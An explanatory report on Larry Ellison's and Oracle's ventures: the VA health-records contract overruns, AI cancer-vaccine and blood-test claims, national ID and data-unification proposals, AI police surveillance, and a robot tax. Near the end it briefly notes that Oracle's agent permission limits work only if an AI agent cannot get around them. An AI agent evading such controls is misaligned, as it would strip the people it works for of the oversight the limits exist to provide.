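Costs have risen sharply. VA had committed $5.85 billion to the Cerner contract by March 2025, or about $850 million a year. It expected to use up the rest of the contract's $10 billion limit by the end of 2026, at about $2.4 billion a year. In August 2026 it raised the limit to $27 billion, which few in Congress knew about in advance. It blamed "unanticipated complexities" and customisation for individual hospitals.

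In 2022 Sicilia, now joint chief executive, had told senators that Oracle would absorb costs above $10 billion caused by "performance or workflow" problems (Will, 2026, *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*). Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman, accused him of lying. Whether Oracle broke its promise depends on how much of the extra $17 billion pays for fixing faults rather than for new installations, and VA has not given Congress enough detail to tell.

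The House Veterans' Affairs Committee voted 19-0 in September to subpoena Ellison and Sicilia (Graham, 2026, *House panel subpoenas Oracle heads over VA health record overhaul’s ballooning costs*). Sicilia testified in November that Oracle's leaders had not influenced the contract negotiations. Ellison is due to testify in December.

The Oracle contract is only part of the bill, which also includes computers, wiring and VA staff. VA now estimates the total at $56.5 billion, and auditors are still waiting for the records behind that figure, according to *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026). An outside estimate from 2022 was $49.8 billion.

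### Customers and the rebuilt system

Oracle lost 57 acute-care customers in about three years after buying Cerner, including 12 health systems with more than 1,000 beds, according to KLAS figures reported by HIT Consultant (2025). It gained some small hospitals in 2022 but lost a net 56 hospitals in 2025, and nearly all of those that left went to Epic. By the end of that year, Oracle had 21.9% of the market and Epic had 43.7%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*.

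Cerner was already losing market share before Oracle bought it, and the losses have continued. Of the Oracle customers KLAS sampled, 30% had no long-term plans to stay, and another 35% either might leave or wanted to but couldn't. For two years, Oracle has declined to give KLAS a list of its new contracts, so KLAS may have missed a few gains.

In response, Oracle launched a rebuilt record system for outpatient care in August 2025. Each chart begins with an AI summary of the patient's conditions and medicines, and doctors can ask questions about the patient in ordinary language. A separate tool uses audio from the appointment to draft notes for the doctor to check. This is close to the voice-operated software Ellison promised in 2021, though in 2022 he said outside experts, not Oracle, would build the AI models.

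The benefits of note-taking tools vary. In a randomised trial published in 2025, which tested two rival products at the University of California, Los Angeles, one reduced the time doctors spent on notes by about 10% and the other made no clear difference. Hospitals may want Oracle's tools even if they don't want its record system. *Larry Ellison’s AI pitch to Epic hospitals* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Ellison offered Oracle's AI modules to hospitals that use Epic in October 2026.

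### Blood tests and 48-hour vaccines

Ellison has a personal reason for his interest in medicine. He told Oracle's conference in October 2026 that his mother died of cancer during his first year at the University of Illinois. His family had decided that he would become a doctor, and he had read a lot about medicine, but he was in denial about how ill she was. *החזון של אורקל* (אור–אל, 2026) reports that he called her death one of the hardest experiences of his life.

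At the Stargate launch on 21 January 2025, Ellison described how AI might treat cancer. Software would examine a blood test for tumour fragments and identify the dangerous ones. A laboratory would sequence the tumour's genes, AI would design a vaccine for that patient, and robots would make it in about 48 hours. He did not say when this would be available to patients.

Blood tests that use machine learning to find cancer already exist, but they miss many cases. In October 2025, the American company GRAIL reported results for 23,161 people who had taken its Galleri test. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 329 of them within a year. The test had flagged 216 people, 133 of whom had cancer, so it caught 40% of the cancers and 38% of its positive results were false. It did better on the deadliest types of cancer, finding about three-quarters of cases.

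Early detection matters only if it leads to fewer advanced cancers or deaths. GRAIL and England's National Health Service ran a trial of GRAIL's test with about 142,000 people, mainly to see whether it reduced the number of cancers diagnosed at stages III and IV. In February 2026 GRAIL announced that the test had not significantly reduced that number, though it reported fewer diagnoses at stage IV.

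The vaccine idea has better support. Researchers compare the genes of a patient's tumour with those of healthy tissue, and software predicts which mutations the immune system is most likely to recognise. They encode up to 34 of these in messenger RNA (mRNA), which the patient's cells use to make the mutated fragments, prompting immune cells to attack them. Moderna and Merck tested this on 157 people who had just had surgery for high-risk melanoma, a skin cancer. All received a standard immunotherapy drug, and 107 also got a personalised vaccine. After five years, the vaccine group had a 49% lower risk of relapse or death than the group given the drug alone.

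That is an impressive result from a small trial. The two companies have enrolled about 1,100 patients in a larger one, and in January 2026 they expected its first results that year. In a separate trial, a vaccine for pancreatic cancer produced an immune response in eight of 16 patients. Six of those eight were still free of cancer about three years later, while seven of the eight who did not respond relapsed. With so few patients, the responders may simply have been healthier to begin with.

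These vaccines also differ from what Ellison described. Patients receive them after surgery to remove a tumour, and researchers design them from the removed tissue. An early cancer found by a blood test may shed too little DNA into the blood to design a vaccine from.

The 48-hour figure is the least supported part of the claim. Moderna's vaccine took about six weeks to make. Producing the mRNA is quick, but the makers must also sequence the tumour, then purify and check the product. The standard sterility test alone takes 14 days, because laboratories must wait to see whether microbes grow. Robots and faster tests could cut the total time a lot, but none of these trials came near two days.

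Regulators have to approve the method of designing and making the vaccine, since every dose is different. None had approved a personalised mRNA cancer vaccine by the start of 2026.

### Most cancers gone in five to ten years

In October 2026 Ellison went further and predicted that most types of cancer would disappear within five years, and certainly within ten. *AI will bring in universal income and everyone will get wealthier* (Nagraj, 2026) reported the forecast as "five to 10 years", with AI speeding up clinical trials.

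The US cancer death rate fell by 34% between 1991 and 2022, or about 1.3% a year. If "gone" means cancer deaths fall by at least half, they would have to drop by 13% a year to meet his five-year date and 7% a year to meet the ten-year one.

Trials are the main reason to doubt the earlier date. Researchers testing whether a drug prevents relapse have to wait until enough patients relapse to compare the groups. For two equal groups, the usual error limits and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of relapses needed is roughly

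$$d \approx \frac{42}{(\ln h)^2}$$

where $h$ is the relapse rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. A drug that halves the rate needs about 90 relapses. One that cuts it by a quarter needs about 510. Suppose a trial enrols 1,000 patients at once and a tenth of those still free of cancer relapse each year. The trial of the stronger drug would take under a year, and that of the weaker one nearly seven.

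Ellison's plan for trials would help here. He says trials take place mostly at large research hospitals in major cities, and that patients could join from anywhere if Oracle's software were connected to rivals' systems. Only about 7% of American adults with cancer enter a treatment trial, so there are many more people to recruit. With 2,000 patients, the trial of the weaker drug would take less than three years. Wider recruitment would also show whether a drug works in groups that trials now tend to leave out.

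AI may also find much more effective drugs, which are quicker to test. But cancer is hundreds of diseases, and personalised vaccines have shown promising results in only a few. Even if AI designed excellent treatments for the rest tomorrow, five years would leave little time to test, approve and manufacture them. Ten years is enough for big improvements in several major cancers, though "certainly" is far too strong.

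### Project Ronin and the Oxford institute

Ellison had already co-founded Project Ronin, whose software monitored cancer patients at home during treatment so that doctors could step in before patients needed to go to hospital. In a 2022 speech, he presented its work with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston as a model for AI in medicine. Lindquist's account of the speech for Oracle, *Larry Ellison Outlines How Oracle Can Help Shape a New Future*, calls Ronin a partner of Oracle but doesn't mention that Ellison co-founded it.

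Ronin closed in 2024, though its medical idea was sound. In a 2017 trial of 766 patients with advanced cancer, those who reported their symptoms online lived a median of 31 months, compared with 26 months for those who received usual care.

His main medical venture is now the Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford. It grew out of a cancer research institute that he funded with a $200 million gift to the University of Southern California in 2016. The Oxford institute is a for-profit company that aims to turn research in health, food, clean energy and AI into products. Ellison committed more than £1 billion to its campus, and in December 2024 the institute agreed to put at least £130 million into joint research with the University of Oxford. In 2025 it added £118 million for a programme that uses AI to study how vaccines protect people. The programme concerns infections rather than cancer,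 but it could help scientists understand which vaccine designs provoke a strong immune response.

The institute has had trouble keeping its leaders. John Bell, a former Oxford professor of medicine who had advised the British government, was its president in 2024 and left in 2025. In August 2025 Ellison announced that he was bringing in Santa Ono, an immunologist and former president of the University of Michigan.

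## Surveillance, government data and work: Ellison's public views on AI, 2001 to 2026

Ellison proposed a national database two decades before his plan for patient records. On 21 September 2001, ten days after the September 11 attacks, he told the San Francisco television station KPIX that Americans needed an identity card holding their photograph and thumbprint. Travellers would put the card in a reader at the airport and scan their thumb, and a database would confirm the match. He said Oracle would provide the software "absolutely free", according to remarks circulated by the mailing list Politech (2001).

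In October he argued in The Wall Street Journal that the government had too many separate databases and should combine them in "a single national file". The government could also phase in digital cards to replace Social Security cards and driving licences, according to a passage quoted in *The Oracle of National ID Cards* (2001).

Ellison soon scaled back his proposal for the card. According to Boston University's *National ID Cards at Center of Civil Liberties Debate*, he said citizens should be free to refuse it, though foreigners would have to carry one. But refusing the card would not have kept anyone out of the database, because it would merge records that agencies already held.

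Rosen (2002) reported in *Silicon Valley's Spy Game* that Oracle would charge for upgrades and maintenance of the donated software. At the usual rates, those fees would exceed the price of the licence after about five years. The Register's *Make ID cards compulsory, urges Oracle boss* (2001) had already accused Ellison of looking after his shareholders. Oracle told Rosen that the US government provided 23% of its licence revenue. David Carey, a former CIA official who ran Oracle's new security centre, said the attacks had "made business a bit easier".

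### Would the database have stopped the hijackers?

In a Playboy interview, *Larry Ellison* (Sheff, 2002), Ellison said that linked databases would probably have caught half of the September 11 hijackers. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, replied that many of them reportedly had identity documents and were in the country legally. An identity card proves who someone is, but that does little good if nobody suspects them.

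Ellison's point about sharing data was stronger. The CIA knew of two of the hijackers, and the State Department put them on a watch list in August 2001, but nobody told the aviation authorities. A shared watch list might have stopped those two without needing everyone else's records.

An ID card can store its owner's fingerprint, so that a scanner compares the holder's thumb only with the print on that card. Ellison instead wanted the prints in a central database, which would also let police search everyone enrolled for the owner of a print left on a glass. The law professor Lawrence Lessig told Rosen that this was probably the most invasive design possible, because the government could identify everyone at a protest. When Rosen suggested keeping the print on the card, Ellison dismissed the idea and said nobody had given him "a substantive example" of the harm.

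He also called legal limits on sharing data between agencies "absurd". Congress had passed the main one in 1974, after the Nixon administration's abuses. In the Playboy interview he accepted that governments could abuse intelligence, but he thought the American government had a good record and that terrorism was the greater danger.

The Bush administration ruled out a national card, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. But in 2005 Congress set national standards for driving licences, which was close to the milder version of Ellison's proposal. Ellison had also predicted to Rosen that a global database would exist within 20 years and run on Oracle, and that "we're going to track everything". No such database existed by 2022.

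### The NSA and Edward Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. That August Ellison told CBS that the agency's surveillance was "absolutely essential" for preventing attacks like the Boston Marathon bombing. He said he would be alarmed if a government used it against political opponents. He also criticised Snowden for not naming anyone whom the NSA had "wrongly injured".

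That is a hard test for a secret programme, since people rarely know that an agency has looked them up. But in September 2013 the NSA's inspector general disclosed 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems, in several cases to spy on partners or former partners. That is a small number for ten years, though it includes only the cases the agency found.

The phone records were not "essential." In January 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case in which they made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled the collection unlawful and Congress ended it.

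### AI watching the police, and everyone else

Ellison made his best-known remarks on surveillance at Oracle's meeting with financial analysts on 12 September 2024. Oracle (2024) lists a replay of his 75-minute question-and-answer session. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* transcribes the relevant part.

He described a $70 body camera made of two lenses on a vest, connected to the officer's smartphone. It records constantly and sends the video to headquarters, where AI monitors it. If an officer beats someone, the software alerts the chief or sheriff. Cameras in police cars would record too, drones would follow fleeing drivers and look for forest fires, and cameras in schools would detect intruders.

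An officer could ask for privacy, for example during lunch or a bathroom break. The camera would keep recording, but nobody could watch that part without a court order. Ellison did not say in this passage whether the AI would still analyse it. He described no privacy rule for anyone except police officers, and he did not say how long police would keep ordinary footage or what authority they would need to search it for a particular citizen.

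Ellison said that the police would be on their best behaviour and that "Citizens will be on their best behavior" too, because "we're constantly recording and reporting everything". He was describing Oracle's products to financial analysts, and he spoke of "our body cameras" and said "we have drones". That context rules out the reading in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison*, which presents the remark as "a dire warning on the erosion of privacy". Hetzner (2024) asked Oracle to clarify the remarks for *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*, but the company did not respond.

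Most of the passage about body cameras concerns police misconduct, which critics sometimes leave out. Ellison's example was the fatal beating of Tyre Nichols by Memphis officers in January 2023, which he said "can't happen" if headquarters is watching. But the officers were wearing body cameras, and a police camera on a pole also filmed them. Recording did not stop them, so Ellison's argument depends on the live alert and on how quickly a supervisor could intervene.

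### What cameras and AI alerts achieve

Trials of ordinary body cameras have had mixed results. In Rialto, California, officers used force about half as often on shifts with cameras. A much larger trial in Washington, DC, which randomly assigned cameras to about 2,200 officers, found no clear effect on force or complaints.

One analysis of ten trials supports Ellison's wish to stop officers from turning off their cameras. Compared with officers without cameras, those who followed the rule to keep recording throughout an encounter used 37% less force, while those who chose when to record used 71% more. The researchers did not randomly assign officers to follow the rule, so some of the difference may be because better-run police forces were more likely to follow it.

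False alarms are a problem for any system that watches all the time. Suppose 1,000 officers each work eight hours, producing 480,000 minutes of video a day, and ten of those minutes show serious misconduct. The AI catches 90% of the bad minutes and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. The share of alerts that are genuine is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 479{,}990} \approx 1.8\%.$$

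That makes about 490 alerts a day. If each takes two minutes to check, two or three people could handle them, which seems a reasonable amount of work to catch nine serious incidents. But at the same error rate, 10,000 street cameras running day and night would produce about 14,400 false alarms a day. Checking them would take 60 people working eight-hour shifts, and a police force that skipped the checks would send officers to confront innocent people.

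Real systems have this problem. ShotSpotter uses microphones and software to detect gunfire. Chicago's inspector general examined about 50,000 of its alerts and reported in 2021 that police had found evidence of a gun crime in 9% of cases. Some of the other alerts were probably real shots that left no evidence. 404 Media also points to Black men whom police misidentified using facial recognition.

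Surveillance cameras prevent some crime, but far less than Ellison's picture of a whole population behaving well implies. A review of 40 years of research found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The effect was greatest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime.

People may also avoid lawful behaviour when they think someone is watching. After Snowden's disclosures, views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by at least a fifth. Ellison treats a change in behaviour as the benefit of surveillance, but it could be the main harm for someone deciding whether to attend a protest or visit a clinic.

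The plan would also suit Oracle's business, because Oracle rents out storage and computing. At 1.8 gigabytes an hour, 1,000 officers on duty every day would produce more than 5 million gigabytes of video a year. A $70 camera is cheap partly because most of the cost moves to storing and processing that video.

### Oracle's own privacy lawsuit

Two months before the analyst meeting, Oracle agreed to pay $115 million to settle a class action over its data-broker business. The plaintiffs, who sued in 2022, alleged that Oracle had built profiles of hundreds of millions of people from their web browsing, purchases and movements, and sold the information without proper consent. Oracle denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the claims were true.

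As part of the settlement, Oracle agreed to stop collecting text that people typed into forms on other companies' websites. It closed its advertising business in September 2024. The case concerned marketing rather than policing, but it gives people less reason to trust Oracle with footage on its promises alone.

### A country's data in one place

Ellison returned to his 2001 theme on 12 February 2025, speaking by video link with the former British prime minister Tony Blair at a conference in Dubai. He said governments had plenty of data, but a country's information might be spread across 3,000 databases. He wanted to "unify all of the national data" so that an AI model could answer any question about the country. The data would include health records and citizens' genomes, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’*. thewinepress,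 a newsletter, quotes him praising the population data held by Britain's National Health Service.

Ellison expected earlier diagnoses, cheaper services and less fraud. His expectation about fraud has good support. The US Government Accountability Office has estimated that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. With access to the full list of reported deaths, the Treasury prevented or recovered $31 million of improper payments in five months. However, this required only one additional list and no genomic data.

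Estonia connects records in another way. Since 2001 its agencies have kept their own databases and requested specific information from each other over a secure network that logs each request. A benefits office can check someone's address without receiving the rest of the file. This would be enough for most of the services Ellison described, though not for researchers who want to train AI on millions of complete records.

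Putting everything in one place also gives hackers more to steal. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions a Chinese-linked attack on the US Treasury in December 2024. Eight days after the Dubai talk, Oracle learned that someone had broken into its old Cerner servers, which held patient data. Ellison could fairly reply that those servers were the kind of outdated system he wants to replace. A central database might well have better defences than 3,000 neglected ones, but a single successful attack could expose far more.

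He also said each country needed data centres on its own soil, just as it needs its own airports. Privacy laws are a real reason for this, but Oracle also stands to benefit because it builds data centres.

### Taxing robots to pay everyone

At Oracle's conference in Las Vegas in October 2026, Ellison said that as robots take over more jobs, governments should tax the value the robots produce instead of people's labour, and use the money to give everyone a "universal high income". Elon Musk had already used the phrase, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026).

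Ellison's example was a house built entirely by robots. If labour made up 80% of the cost, he said, the cost could fall by 80%. That is true only if the robots are free. If labour is a share $\ell$ of the cost, and robots cost a fraction $r$ of the wages they replace, the saving is

$$\ell\,(1-r).$$

| Cost of robots, as a share of the wages they replace | Fall in the cost of the house |
|---|---|
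| 0% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% |

The 80% figure is also high if it covers only labour on the building site. Construction accounts for about 64% of the price of a new American house, and most of the rest is land, profit and overheads. If site labour were 40% of construction costs, replacing it with robots that cost nothing would cut the price by about 26%. Counting the labour used to produce bricks and timber would give a larger figure, but robots would then have to take over those industries too.

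The tax would leave less of the saving for the buyer. If a $500,000 house includes $400,000 of labour, and robots do that work for $100,000, the saving is $300,000. If the tax takes half of that, the house costs $350,000, a fall of 30%.

A "high" income of $60,000 a year for each of roughly 265 million American adults would cost about $16 trillion, around half of US economic output in 2025. The robot tax would also have to replace income and payroll taxes, which raise more than $4 trillion a year. This is possible if robots make the economy several times larger, as Ellison expects. But the high income would have to come after that growth, and people could lose their jobs well before then.

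Others in the industry have suggested different ways to share the gains. Knight reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. Altman prefers to give people a stake in AI through a public wealth fund or a share of computing power. A tax on company profits or capital gains would avoid the difficulty in Ellison's plan of deciding how much of a company's output comes from robots.

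### AI risk and regulation

In his October 2025 keynote, Ellison called AI "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and said it would solve humanity's hardest problems, according to The National (2025). At the 2026 conference, he said it would make everyone richer and healthier. Altman, a guest there, warned of many dangers along the way, as אור–אל reported. In September, Altman had said that the public was right to fear AI's power and that companies should not make safety depend on what their rivals do (Constantin (2026), in *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*).

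The danger Ellison has described most clearly is political misuse. In 2013 he said he would object if one party used surveillance against the other. That risk applies equally to the systems he proposed in 2024 and 2025, and requiring a court order to view footage of an officer's lunch break does little to reduce it.

Oracle does sell protection against smaller failures. At the 2026 conference it showed software that gives an AI agent the same limits as the employee it works for. If the employee may approve payments of up to $100,000, the agent has to ask a person before paying more. This is sensible for office work, but it only works if the agent can't get around the controls.

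It is unclear whether Ellison would support legal limits on advanced AI, or an agreement among AI companies to develop it more slowly. Oracle would have a strong reason to oppose a slowdown, because it has to pay for its data centres whether or not OpenAI needs them on schedule.

### Where his views carry weight

Ellison has more ways to promote these ideas than most executives. His foundation has given or pledged more than £250 million to the Tony Blair Institute since 2021. The institute advises governments on technology and has argued for a national data library in Britain, so Blair was not a neutral interviewer in Dubai. But Blair has long supported digital identity, and he wanted identity cards as prime minister, years before Ellison funded his institute.

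Oracle also helps run TikTok in the United States. Since January 2026 it has owned 15% of the joint venture that took over the app's American operations. It stores the users' data and checks the security of the algorithm that chooses their videos. *Larry Ellison once predicted 'citizens will be on their best behavior'* (Ma, 2025) discusses this role alongside Ellison's surveillance remarks. Oracle's stake does not give it control of the venture, and guarding the data is different from deciding what people see.

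His family has more direct power over a news organisation. In August 2025 Skydance, the film company run by his son David, merged with Paramount, the owner of CBS, in a deal that Larry Ellison largely financed. David runs the combined company.

In March 2026 President Trump appointed Larry Ellison to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, alongside Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The council can recommend policies on AI but cannot make them.
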